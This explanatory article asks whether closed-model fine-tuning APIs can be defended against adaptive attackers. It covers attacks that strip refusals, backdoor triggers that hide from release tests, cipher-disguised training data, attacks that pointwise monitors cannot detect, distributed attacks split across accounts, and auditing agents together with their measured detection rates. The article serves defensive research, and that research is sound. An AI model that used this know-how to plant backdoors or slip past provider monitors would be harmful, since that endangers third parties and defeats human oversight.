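# Can fine-tuning APIs for closed AI models be made safe against adaptive attackers?

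## What is a closed-model fine-tuning API, and what would "safe" mean?

A fine-tuning API is a hosted service that trains an AI company's model further on data a customer uploads, then lets the customer use the result without releasing the model itself. The models here are large language models, which generate text using billions of numerical parameters called weights. A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines and gives customers access over the internet, whereas anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and train it without supervision. OpenAI and Microsoft have both offered fine-tuning of closed models, but OpenAI is winding its service down and no longer admits new users.

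Businesses fine-tune models to do things like sort documents into their own categories or answer in a fixed format. Before release, a company trains its model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with crimes. Fine-tuning raises a safety question because it changes the same weights that produce these refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that this kind of safeguard works for a fixed model that users can only prompt, but does not necessarily cover users who can retrain it.

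### What the customer supplies and what the provider keeps

OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* covers the simpler of two common methods. The customer writes a file of example prompts, each paired with the answer the model should give, and training adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. If p(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to answer y after prompt x, training adjusts the weights to minimize the sum of −log p(y | x) over all the examples. That sum has no term for the model's existing refusals. OpenAI accepts files with as few as ten examples and recommends starting with fifty.

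The other method, described in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, doesn't need example answers. The customer supplies prompts and a grader, which is a program or a second model that scores answers numerically. For each prompt in the dataset, the service samples several answers, runs the grader on them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This method cannot teach a task at which the model never succeeds, because there is then no good answer to reinforce. The difference between the methods matters to a defender because a supervised training file shows the answers the customer wants, whereas the prompts in a reinforcement job may look ordinary and much of what the customer is asking for is in the grader.

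According to OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, the service returns the job's status and, once training is complete, the name of the tuned model, which the customer can then prompt like any other model. The customer may also get intermediate versions of the model and a running log of training scores. Microsoft lets only the customer who ordered a tuned model use it, but hosts the model on its own machines. So the customer has black-box access, meaning they can query the model and read its output. The provider has white-box access, meaning it can also read the weights and the model's internal activity, before and after training.

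### One job from upload to use

A fine-tuning job is a single submission, which includes the dataset, the training run on it and the resulting model. The provider can intervene at six points in this process.

The provider can vet customers before they submit a fine-tuning job, by deciding who may open an account and which accounts get extra privileges. Microsoft, for instance, lets approved organisations change the content filters on the models they deploy.

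The provider then screens the training data. OpenAI runs an automated check on the training file when a job starts, and a file that has passed can be used in later jobs without further delay. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a check for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the check finds any of these above a set severity level, the job fails, and the customer gets a message naming the categories and isn't charged.

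Screening of this sort can also block innocent customers. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a post on a Microsoft support forum, Ayala (2025) describes a job that failed because the data contained violent material. The data was for a classifier, which presumably had to see such material to recognise it, and the organisation's approval to change its filters had not carried over to the training check. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complains that OpenAI rejected a file as unsafe although its own moderation tool had flagged none of the entries. These are customers' own accounts and nobody has checked them, but any screen that judges content without knowing its purpose would have trouble with a case like the classifier.

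The provider controls nearly everything during training. It chooses the algorithm, and it could mix its own safety examples into the customer's data or limit how much the weights change. The customer picks a base model from a list and adjusts a few settings.

After training, the provider runs release tests on the model before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI evaluates the model in 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm instructions and advice on illicit acts. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many of the examined answers fail. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and blocks it if harmful replies exceed an acceptable rate. Such thresholds let through a model that fails occasionally. Both tests judge the model's replies to prompts, so they can find only behaviour that those prompts bring out.

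Once the model is in use, the provider can monitor it. Microsoft filters prompts and outputs and blocks a request when either exceeds a severity threshold, though customers can reconfigure these filters. Microsoft has also offered a monitoring feature that identifies potentially abusive end users from live traffic.

The last point is account action, where the provider switches off a model, suspends a customer or reviews that customer's earlier jobs. This is possible only because the weights never left the provider. The provider can still withdraw a closed model if harmful behaviour comes to light a month after release, but nobody can recall weights that have been downloaded.

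### Three kinds of harm

People worry about at least three different risks from fine-tuning APIs, and a defence that works against one may do little against another.

One kind of attacker is a customer who wants a harmful model for personal use, typically one that answers requests the original refuses. This customer both trains and uses the model, so the provider is the only party they have to deceive. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that such a customer could remove most of the refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main models, for less than 20 cents.

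Another is the customer who plants hidden behaviour that hurts third parties, the people who use or rely on whatever the customer builds with the model. This is usually a backdoor, which appears only when the input meets a condition known to whoever planted it. An input that meets the condition is called a trigger. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey of attacks and defences, note that triggers have grown from single words to long templates, themes and changes of language, so a trigger is better thought of as a kind of pattern than as a particular word. Someone other than the customer could also plant a backdoor. Li and colleagues treat the ability to slip bad samples into training data as a separate form of access, and a contractor who prepares data for an honest firm would have it.

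Hidden behaviour is also useful to someone who only wants a harmful model for themselves, since it can keep the release tests from detecting that the model is harmful. Qi and colleagues made a model that gave fully harmful answers to 4.2% of harmful requests in an ordinary test, not far from the original model's 1.8%. With the trigger present, it gave fully harmful answers to 63.3%.

In the remaining kind of harm, a customer with no bad intent trains on harmless data and accidentally weakens the safeguards. Qi and colleagues were the first to measure this widely on a hosted model. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on two public collections of everyday instructions, Alpaca and Dolly, and put 330 harmful requests to it before and after training. The share of replies that GPT-4 gave the worst harmfulness score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after one pass through Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly.

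Later work on open-weight models has confirmed the effect. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found it in two 7-billion-parameter models after training on school mathematics, film-review sentiment and code. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and measured its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests it answers instead of refusing. Twenty passes over mathematics problems raised the rate from 1.5% to 14.5%, and twenty passes over database code raised it to 45%. The damage varied a good deal with the subject matter, and it grew with every increase in training they tried.

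*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest figures. In the same Llama model, 100 Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate from 6.2% to 75.4%. In a version first given 256 extra safety examples, the rate rose from 0% to 85.7%. When the researchers repeated this with subsets chosen to conflict as little as possible with the model's safety training, the rate still exceeded 50% every time. If that holds generally, a provider cannot avoid the problem by removing a few examples that happen to conflict strongly with safety training.

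Those figures may not carry straight over to a commercial service. The run that produced the 75.4% figure updated every weight in the model and cut its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. A paying customer would probably notice that and start again. With LoRA, a cheaper method that restricts the update to a small number of added parameters, the same 100 examples left the attack success rate at 2.4%, lower than where it began. The LoRA result with 5,000 examples is more worrying, because the attack success rate reached 44.8% while MMLU fell only to 65.3%. The customer would then have a model that seems fine but has lost much of its ability to refuse.

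Guo and colleagues argue that the loss comes from where refusal happens in the model. They say a model recognises a harmful request well before its final layers, which then turn that recognition into a refusal. Ordinary training disturbs this last stage but leaves the recognition mostly intact. To test this, they copied the final-layer activity of the undamaged model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. The explanation is also consistent with how easily the damage was repaired, since ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after the 100-example run. These results come from open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether much larger models behave the same way. For hosted models, the evidence is still Qi's, from a 2023 model.

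### What makes an attacker adaptive

Innocent customers respond to the provider's checks only by fixing the problems those checks report. This makes accidents a fairly ordinary testing problem. If the provider measures how often they happen in a good sample of jobs, the rate should hold for similar future jobs. Malicious customers are different because they look for whatever the checks miss.

An adaptive attacker knows or learns how the defence works and changes the attack in response. The idea comes from research on images altered to fool classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defined an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence and limited only by the threat model (the stated assumptions about what an attacker can see and do). If the defender changes the defence, it has to be tested again against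 an attacker who knows the new version. The paper also recommended scoring a defence in each case against the attack that works best in that case. A provider that catches 95% of a fixed set of old attacks has therefore learned little about whether it would catch the attack its next attacker chooses.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) says more bluntly that withstanding attackers who do not adapt is a bare minimum, and that a test against them alone is "of very limited utility". An attack suited to old defences may fail against a new one only because it fits poorly, which an attacker could correct. Google's researchers reached the same view in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which covers attacks that hide instructions in material a model reads. They therefore tested their defences against attacks tuned to those defences.

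"Knows or learns" covers two abilities that *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) separates. An attacker may understand the mechanism in advance and design around it, or may start out ignorant, watch how the system responds, and adjust. To test the second ability, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) lets its adaptive attacker query the defended system for up to ten rounds, while its non-adaptive attacker uses one fixed attack. It also includes an attacker who refines the attack on a different system and then tries it on the target without practising there. All three attackers have counterparts in fine-tuning, where a rejected job takes the place of a failed query. Only the method of testing applies to fine-tuning, though, because the success rates in these papers come from other kinds of attack.

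The provider of a fine-tuning API generally sees the training data, the weights before and after training, the model's internal activity and all the traffic the finished model handles. It also decides how training runs and whether to deploy the model. It does not know what the customer intends, or what the trigger is if there is one.

In the threat model of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker chooses only the training data, while the provider controls the architecture, the training objective and the optimisation procedure. This is accurate for supervised fine-tuning but a little too narrow for reinforcement fine-tuning, where the customer also writes the grader. The attacker never sees the weights, but they can read the provider's documentation. OpenAI's lists the 13 test categories but doesn't give the thresholds. The attacker also learns whether each job passed and which categories it failed.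 OpenAI tells customers which categories failed so that they can repair their data, and an honest customer who has accidentally weakened a model needs that information.

The attacker also moves after the provider has fixed its screening and tests. This is the provider's main disadvantage, but it is not total, because the provider can change its checks between jobs. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports that a dataset had once produced a model that passed the safety tests, but now produced one that failed with the same settings. A reply mentions an update that OpenAI had since rolled out. The provider can also monitor the model and act against the account after the attacker's move, because the attacker can only use the model on the provider's machines.

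### Three meanings of "safe"

In the strictest sense, "safe" means that every attack the threat model allows has a zero or negligible chance of producing a usable harmful model. A single working attack disproves this claim. Establishing it takes a proof or something close to one, because a list of failed attacks doesn't rule out others that might work. The definition must also require that most innocent customers still get their models, since otherwise a service that rejected every job would count as safe.

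In a weaker sense, a service is safe against an attacker if the burden of getting a working harmful model outweighs the model's value to them. That burden includes the fees, time, skill and failed attempts on the attacker's easiest route, plus the risk of losing the account or being identified. Safety in this sense always depends on the attacker. A defence that deters a bored teenager may be only a minor expense for a criminal group, and the 20 cents that Qi and colleagues spent in 2023 would not have deterred either of them.

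In the last meaning, the service is safe if it adds no risk beyond what attackers could already pose by other means, such as training an open-weight model. Specialists call this added risk the marginal risk. A service with no defences could therefore count as safe if a freely available model were just as capable and just as easy to misuse. Whether the service counts as safe can also change when someone else publishes a better open model, even if the provider does nothing.

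One result shows how much these meanings differ. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested an AI agent that examines a job's dataset along with the model before and after training. The agent flagged 50% of malicious jobs (its detection rate) and wrongly flagged 1% of innocent ones (its false positive rate). If "safe" means that no attack can succeed, the agent fails that standard because half the malicious jobs go through. If it means that attacks take too much money or effort, the answer depends on what happens when the agent catches a job. An attacker who loses a verified business account each time faces a much bigger obstacle than one who gets an error message and can try again. The detection rate alone doesn't measure marginal risk, which depends on how the models that got through compare with what the same people could have made elsewhere.

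Whether these services can be safe therefore depends on what "safe" means. Nobody has yet shown that a generally useful fine-tuning service can rule out every attack, and the evidence so far suggests it can't. Making attacks too expensive looks achievable against some attackers but doubtful against others. Whether the service adds risk depends mostly on how far the closed model is ahead of open ones, so this has to be reassessed for each new model. Accidental weakening needs a separate answer, because a provider could stop every attacker and still give an honest customer a model that no longer refuses harmful requests.

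## Is it enough to check training examples and conversations one at a time?

In much of the screening on a fine-tuning API, a classifier decides whether each training example, or each conversation with the finished model, is harmful on its own, without comparing it with any other. Specialists call this pointwise detection. It requires few resources and catches attackers who upload openly harmful data. But a dataset can teach a model something harmful even though every example in it is harmless, and pointwise detection cannot catch this.

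### How the checks work and why providers use them

A pointwise check of uploaded data gives each example a harm score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The provider rejects the file if too many examples are flagged. This count covers the whole file, but the classifier scores each example separately.

*Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that, at the time, OpenAI used a moderation model to check every row of a training file and rejected the file if the model flagged even one. When the researchers submitted openly harmful data, the model flagged 99% of it and the job failed. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) quotes a looser rule from OpenAI's documentation a year later, under which OpenAI rejects a file only if it contains too many violating examples.

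It is hard for a provider to avoid accepting files with a few flagged examples. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one innocent example in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent of each other. A file of 1,000 innocent examples then has a 0.999^1000, or 37%, chance of passing with nothing flagged, so a provider that rejected files over a single flag would turn away most innocent customers with files of that size. But accepting files with a few flags may also let a few openly harmful examples through.

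The check works the same way on live conversations, scoring a prompt, a reply or a whole transcript. The checker may be a small classifier trained on categories of harm, or a general language model with written instructions about what to flag. It can look for violations of the provider's rules or for unusual text, such as a reply the original model would have been very unlikely to write.

One reason to check examples one at a time is that it takes less computation. A file of 1,000 examples needs 1,000 verdicts, which the provider can compute in parallel. Comparing every pair would take 499,500 checks, and there are 2^1000 possible groups of examples, too many to examine. Individual verdicts are also cheap. OpenAI offers developers its moderation classifier for free, according to its *Safety best practices*.

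Pointwise checks are also easy to explain to customers. A customer can act on a rejection message like Microsoft's, which names the types of harm. A rejection because harmless examples look suspicious together would be much harder to act on or dispute. Pointwise checks also don't require the provider to keep data from earlier checks. Microsoft tells customers that it doesn't store their training data for these evaluations and keeps only the final verdict on whether they can deploy the model. To compare a customer's jobs over several months, a provider would have to keep more than that.

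### Why better classifiers solve only part of the problem

People who doubt that fine-tuning can be secured often point to two attacks. Halawi and colleagues used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions, disguising the harmful material so that it passed upload screening, safety tests and filters on the model's replies. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, got models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to comply with almost any harmful request. Google's service did not screen uploads, but OpenAI and the Amazon service hosting Anthropic's model did.

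The disguise in the 2024 attack was also a weakness, because disguised text looks strange. Davies and colleagues tested two monitors on conversations of the same kind. The first, which looked only for violations of OpenAI's rules, flagged between 13% and 33% of them, depending on the disguise and the subject. Adding a second monitor, which looked for anything suspicious, raised this to between 66% and 77%. A more capable model used as the monitor could often read the hidden content outright. In later work, activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, detected over 99% of this kind of attack (*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, 2025).

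Davies and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, argue that an attack can leave no traces like these, in which case improving the classifier would not be enough. They call an attack pointwise undetectable if every training example and every later conversation is both benign and unsuspicious. An item is benign if the user and the model both keep to the provider's policies, and unsuspicious if the original model might well have written the same reply.

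A classifier that checks items one at a time fails against such an attack if each item is exactly as probable in the attacker's data as in an honest customer's. Its detection rate per item then equals its false positive rate, so if it wrongly flags 1% of honest items, it also flags 1% of the attacker's. A better classifier doesn't change this, because the harm comes from how the attacker's items relate to each other, and no single item distinguishes the two customers.

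Two assumptions make this possible. The first is that providers allow innocent requests that contain harmful text. OpenAI's published rules, for example, allow its models to translate a threat or classify an abusive message. The second is that a model's responses vary in harmless ways, in their wording or in which of several correct answers they give. This variation can carry information to someone who knows what it stands for.

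A provider could try to make either assumption false. It could refuse anything that contains harmful text, but then it would lose translators, content moderators and customers building classifiers for violent material, such as the one Microsoft's screening rejected. It would also have to bar harmful text from live use as well as training data, because the researchers found that the attack still worked when the training data contained none. Removing the variation looks harder still. A provider might rewrite every reply in a standard wording, but replies could still vary when a question has several correct answers.

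Davies and colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's service, where their tuned models answered harmful multiple-choice questions and the added monitors blocked only a small share of the conversations. Halawi and colleagues had expected a cat-and-mouse game in which attackers and defenders both keep improving, but Davies and colleagues argue that defenders cannot win it if their monitors only check training examples and conversations one at a time.

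### What the argument leaves open

The result is narrower than the paper's first title suggests. The original text limited its claim to checks that judge one item at a time and keep no memory of earlier ones, so the paper does not prove that fine-tuning APIs are indefensible. Davies and colleagues later presented it at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, as *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*. The abstract of this version ends by recommending research on "multi-point defences", which examine several items together.

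The experiments also cover only multiple-choice questions. The researchers sketch an extension to free text, but they didn't test it and thought it might make the model less capable. This limit probably matters, because a choice among four answers carries at most two bits of information, whereas a page of instructions carries thousands. An attacker limited to multiple-choice answers would need very many replies to get one page out of the model, and a provider could look for that traffic. The attacker in the experiments also had a supply of similar questions with known answers, which someone looking for knowledge they lack may not have.

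Davies and colleagues say that they don't consider this the most practical attack and that publishing it doesn't raise the risk in the short term. That seems right, since less careful attacks were much easier in the same period. The result is useful because it shows providers which improvements cannot be sufficient.

It also does not cover several other defences that the researchers list: safety tests on the finished model, safe examples mixed into the training data, activation probes, and detectors that examine many data points at once. They suggest ways an attacker might make detection across many data points harder, but they did not build such a detector and try to evade it.

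### A worked example with coin flips

A collection of records can contain evidence that no single record contains. Suppose a museum picks visitors for a survey by flipping a coin. For each visitor, a guard writes down the ticket number, the time, the group size and the result of the flip. A dishonest guard follows a secret rule instead of flipping the coin, such as writing "heads" whenever the digits of the ticket number add up to an even number.

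Now an inspector gets one record: ticket 4417, 10:32, two adults, heads. The ticket's digits add up to 16, so the record fits the secret rule. But an honest coin would also come up heads half the time, and the inspector doesn't know which rule to look for. About half of all conceivable rules give heads for this ticket, so the record is no evidence about whether the guard is honest. Reading a thousand records wouldn't help if the inspector forgot each one before reading the next.

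With the records side by side, the inspector can test a list of R candidate rules. An honest record matches any given rule with probability 1/2, so n honest records all match it with probability 2^−n. The probability that at least one of the R rules matches all n honest records is at most R × 2^−n. To keep that false alarm probability below a, the inspector needs

n ≥ log2(R/a).

For a million candidate rules and a = 1%, this is log2(100,000,000), or about 26.6, so 27 records are enough. If the guard's rule is on the list and the guard always follows it, the inspector is certain to find it, because the true rule matches every record. With a billion rules, 37 records are enough.

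The inspector's work grows much faster. A wrong rule fails on each honest record with probability 1/2, so the inspector can discard it after two records on average. Checking a million rules therefore takes about two million comparisons, and checking a billion takes about two billion. Collecting the records takes little effort compared with searching for the rule.

A pointwise check fails because the rule is secret. If the inspector already knew the rule, they could mark each record separately as a match or a mismatch and count the matches. An upload filter that counts flagged examples does the same with categories of harm defined in advance, but it can't identify a new category from a single example.

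A guard could also use the rule only some of the time. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), a theoretical and experimental study of monitoring across many accounts, gives the standard result for a test that collects independent observations until it is confident. Such a test needs about ln(1/a)/D observations on average, where D measures how much the suspect data differ from honest data per observation. If the guard always follows the rule, D is ln 2 and the formula gives log2(1/a), as before for a single rule. Testing R rules means replacing a with a/R. If a suspect record matches the rule with probability q, then D = q ln(2q) + (1 − q) ln(2(1 − q)). For a million rules at a = 1%, the numbers are as follows.

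| Records that follow the rule | Records that match it | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 27 |
| Half | 75% | about 141 |
| One in five | 60% | about 915 |

Diluting the pattern makes the inspector wait longer, but they will eventually find it as long as D stays above zero. If D is exactly zero, the suspect data are distributed just like the honest data, and waiting never helps. A pointwise checker faces this case from the start because it compares single records, and single suspect records don't differ from honest ones.

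The inspector's advantage depends on the list of rules not being too long. Suppose a rule could depend in any way on 20 yes-or-no facts about each visitor. There are 2^20, or about a million, combinations of facts, so there are 2 to the power of about a million possible rules. By the formula, the inspector then needs more than a million records. In a shorter log where no combination repeats, every sequence of flips, including an honest one, perfectly fits some rule on the list. But an attacker who uses a fine-tuning API is also limited, because the model has to learn the pattern from the uploaded examples and apply it to new questions, which it could not do with such an arbitrary rule. The inspector therefore only needs to test rules that a model can learn. There are far fewer of these, though nobody can simply write them down.

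So the limit that Davies and colleagues found applies only to pointwise checks. It doesn't apply to an auditor that examines a job as a whole, like the agent in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. Whether such an auditor finds the pattern depends on how well it searches.

### Looking across many conversations

Evidence from live monitoring suggests that checking many items together can work in practice, although it comes from ordinary model use, not fine-tuning. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which attackers used Anthropic's coding tool against thirty victims and split the work into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic uncovered the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

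Brown and colleagues reproduced this situation in simulated traffic. A standard monitor, which scored one conversation at a time, caught nearly every attack within a single conversation but only 20% of those split across accounts. They then built a monitor that scores each request as before, but also converts it into a list of numbers representing its meaning and groups it with similar earlier requests from any account. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and decides whether they form one attack.

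This monitor caught the split attacks about 30% earlier than the standard one. It compares each new request with a summary of each group instead of with every earlier request, which avoids most of the computation that makes comparison across items look impractical. About 99% of traffic had almost no extra delay. The researchers then tested the monitor for two months against a team of attackers who had full access to it, and improved it in response. Its advantage over the standard monitor shrank as innocent traffic grew, which is a concern for a provider with millions of users.

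Brown's monitor may not carry over directly to the attack of Davies and colleagues. It adds up weak signs of suspicion, so it needs several requests that each look at least slightly wrong. If every request looks ordinary, the monitor has nothing to add up and would have to look for patterns across the whole collection.

Structure can be a misleading sign of an attack, because honest data has plenty of it too. Khilar studied campaigns to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers through many accounts. Monitors of single accounts caught essentially none of these campaigns. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts acting together caught the most concentrated ones in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms, in data not used to design it. But this monitor detects coordination, and honest customers also coordinate. When Khilar simulated honest customers testing a model on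 a standard set of mathematics questions from three or ten accounts, it raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks. Khilar also found no reliable detector for campaigns that made up 2.5% or less of the accounts.

This difficulty is probably worse with fine-tuning customers, because they usually fine-tune a model to teach it a consistent pattern. For example, a company that wants every answer in its house style will upload training examples that all share that style. A checker that finds a hidden rule in a dataset must therefore also decide whether the rule is harmful.

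One of Khilar's results, applied to fine-tuning jobs, limits how many attacks a check can catch when some honest jobs look like the attack. A check cannot treat two jobs differently if they look the same in every respect it examines. Suppose that a share π of honest jobs looks exactly like the attack, and that the check flags jobs of this appearance with probability p. It then wrongly flags at least π × p of all honest jobs. If the provider allows a false positive rate of at most a, p can't exceed a/π. With a = 1% and π = 5%, the check catches at most 20% of the attacks, however much data each job contains. If π is only 1%, the limit rises to 100% and no longer restricts the check. To know how many attacks a check on whole jobs could catch, a provider therefore has to find out how often its honest customers upload data with the same kind of pattern as the attack.

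## How well can an auditor recognise a malicious job as a whole?

People are too slow and expensive to carry out a job-level audit, an examination of the job as a whole, for every customer. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (October 2025), Sarah Egler, John Schulman and Nicholas Carlini gave the work to an AI agent, a language model that uses software tools over many steps, and tested it on models tuned through OpenAI's service. The agent detected about 50% of attacks that are hard to see in individual training examples. Its 1% false positive rate is much less certain than this detection rate.

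### How the agent audits a job

The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, given written instructions but no special training. The researchers chose it over Anthropic's Opus 4 because Opus 4's safeguards made it refuse to handle some of the material.

The agent can open training examples one at a time, or have another model summarise the whole file in chunks. It can ask the original and the tuned model the same question and compare their answers. It can also write and run code, and run a standard test of 330 harmful requests. It chooses each step based on what it has found so far. After about 20 steps it writes a report with a risk score from 0 to 10, and the provider treats any job that scores at or above a chosen threshold as malicious.

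The agent can also adapt the standard test to the job, which helps because generic safety tests are poor at finding behaviour that appears only under special conditions. If a share s of the test's requests meet a backdoor's condition, and the model answers those harmfully with probability h, then the backdoor should produce about n × s × h harmful replies in n requests. For a rare trigger, s is practically zero, so the test finds nothing even if h is 100%, and making it longer barely helps.

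The agent can get around this by using the training file, because the model usually learned the condition from it. The agent reads some examples, guesses the condition, and rewrites the 330 requests to meet it. If the guess is right, s rises from about zero to one. In one audit, the agent worked out a code from a few training examples and wrote a harmful request in it. The original model gave a confused reply, while the tuned model gave a harmful answer in the same code.

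### What each tool added

Egler and colleagues reproduced eight published attacks, confirmed that each one worked, and trained five innocent models. For every combination of tools, the agent audited each of the 13 models 20 times, giving 160 audits of malicious jobs and 100 of innocent ones. They report over 1,400 audits in all. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the attack datasets, so the detection rates below are mostly for attacks that would get past an upload screen.

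| Tools available to the agent | Detection with no false positives | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard harm test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions, standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions, summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
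| Data, questions, adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, questions, adapted test, summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same four plus running code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Questioning the models was nearly useless on its own, since an agent that hasn't seen the data has little basis for choosing questions. Summaries helped with attacks that hide a little harmful data in a large innocent file. If one example in 100 is malicious, an agent that opens 20 at random has only an 18% chance of seeing a malicious one (1 − 0.99^20).

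More tools did not always improve detection. Adding summaries to the adapted test cut detection at 1% false positives from 47.7% to 4.2%, and adding the ability to run code then raised it to 56.2%. Running code probably does not explain the whole 52-point rise, especially since the two configurations are almost level at 5% false positives. The more likely cause is how the agent scored a few innocent jobs. Because it gives whole-number scores, the provider has few thresholds to choose from, and a handful of innocent jobs with very high scores can rule out the threshold that catches most attacks. The researchers did find that extra tools raised the scores of some innocent jobs as well as malicious ones.

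Repeating the audit caught many more attacks. In another version, ten agents audited the job separately, and an eleventh read their reports, investigated further and gave the final score. With only the data and questions, this version caught 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. So much of the single agent's error seems to come from chance variation between runs. A single audit with these two tools cost about $1, while the average job in the study cost $120 to train, so ten or more audits would be affordable.

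### How far the figures can be trusted

The 1% false positive rate behind the 56.2% figure is one false alarm in 100 audits. If those had been audits of 100 unrelated jobs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be 0.03% to 5.4%. But they were 20 audits each of five datasets, which is even weaker evidence about the variety of honest customers. Even if 45% of honest datasets regularly set off a false alarm, five datasets picked at random would include none of them about 5% of the time (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05).

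Several of the five were deliberately difficult, including a language with little training data and insecure code written for teaching. The agent's false positive rate on routine business jobs might therefore be lower than 1%.

Some of the high scores for innocent jobs were also reasonable. The model trained on the rare language sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not much use. Qi and colleagues measured this kind of accidental weakening in 2023. The experiment counts a flag on such a model as a mistake, but a provider might well want to stop the model and help the customer repair it. Suspending the account would need evidence of intent, which a weakened model doesn't provide. A strong auditor can also get harmful replies out of an innocent model, so it has to check whether the original model gives similar replies when tested the same way.

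Another weakness of the detection rate is that it gives eight attacks equal weight, while a real attacker would choose the one the agent misses most often. With all tools, the agent caught each attack at least some of the time. It did worst on an attack whose data gives no visible hint of its purpose, though that attack may be impractical for most customers because it can require a second, already misbehaving model of the same architecture.

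All eight attacks also existed before the agent did. Egler and colleagues expect future attackers to use data that the agent cannot understand or that distracts or manipulates it. Their own attempts to distract it failed, but they think a sophisticated attacker might succeed. The 56.2% result therefore comes from attacks that were not adapted to the agent, and is probably an upper estimate for this version of it.

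### What a flag means when attacks are rare

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are malicious, and the agent performs exactly as reported. It catches 10 × 0.562, or about 6, of the malicious jobs and wrongly flags 9,990 × 0.01, or about 100, of the innocent ones. The share of flags that are right is

5.62 / (5.62 + 99.9) = 5.3%.

About 18 of every 19 flagged customers have therefore done nothing wrong, even though the agent judges about 99% of innocent jobs correctly. This result depends heavily on the share of jobs that are malicious and on the false positive rate, and nobody outside the providers knows either number. If 100 of the 10,000 jobs were malicious, 36% of flags would be correct. If 10 were malicious but the false positive rate was 5.4%, the agent would flag about 540 innocent customers, and only 1% of flags would be correct.

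A provider could hardly suspend accounts on this evidence, but it could have people review the flagged jobs. If each review took two hours of a specialist's time at $100 an hour, reviewing 106 flags would cost about $21,000, or $3,800 for each malicious job among them. If customers paid $120 a job, the 10,000 jobs would bring in $1.2 million, so the reviews would take less than 2% of revenue. The agent's reports should speed up the reviews, since they often explain how the attack works and include harmful replies that a reviewer can try to reproduce on both models.

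Review would achieve less than a provider might expect for the price. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the malicious jobs they see and clear 95% of the innocent ones. The provider then blocks about five attackers and five honest customers. The other five attackers get their models, four of them because the agent never flagged their jobs for review. An attacker who is caught may also submit another job. About 100 honest customers wait for a decision, and they are likely to be the same kinds of customer each time, such as those who teach computer security or work in rare languages. Running the agent again doesn't help them much, because repetition removes random errors but not a consistent misreading of unusual data.

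### Better auditors in 2026

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) have since tested many more tools for finding hidden behaviour. For *AuditBench*, they built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring a particular country's interests. An agent questioned each model, with or without extra tools, and then made ten guesses at the behaviour. Without extra tools, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

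They also suggest why extra tools can hurt. Agents often ignored a useful tool, never using a simpler form of text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools led agents to follow false leads. When the agent received summaries of an earlier automated investigation, it questioned the model about a third as often and missed behaviours it would normally have found. Agents also sometimes guessed wrong despite having good evidence. The same problems may have affected Egler's agent, though the threshold effect seems enough to explain its largest swing.

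Sheshadri and colleagues made these attacks adaptive in one respect, by training the models not to confess when questioned. Success averaged only 22.2% on the hardest group, where no tool improved on plain questioning by more than 2.1 percentage points. But the agent also had no access to the training data, which had helped Egler's agent so much. The study gives no false positive rate because every model it tested had a hidden behaviour.

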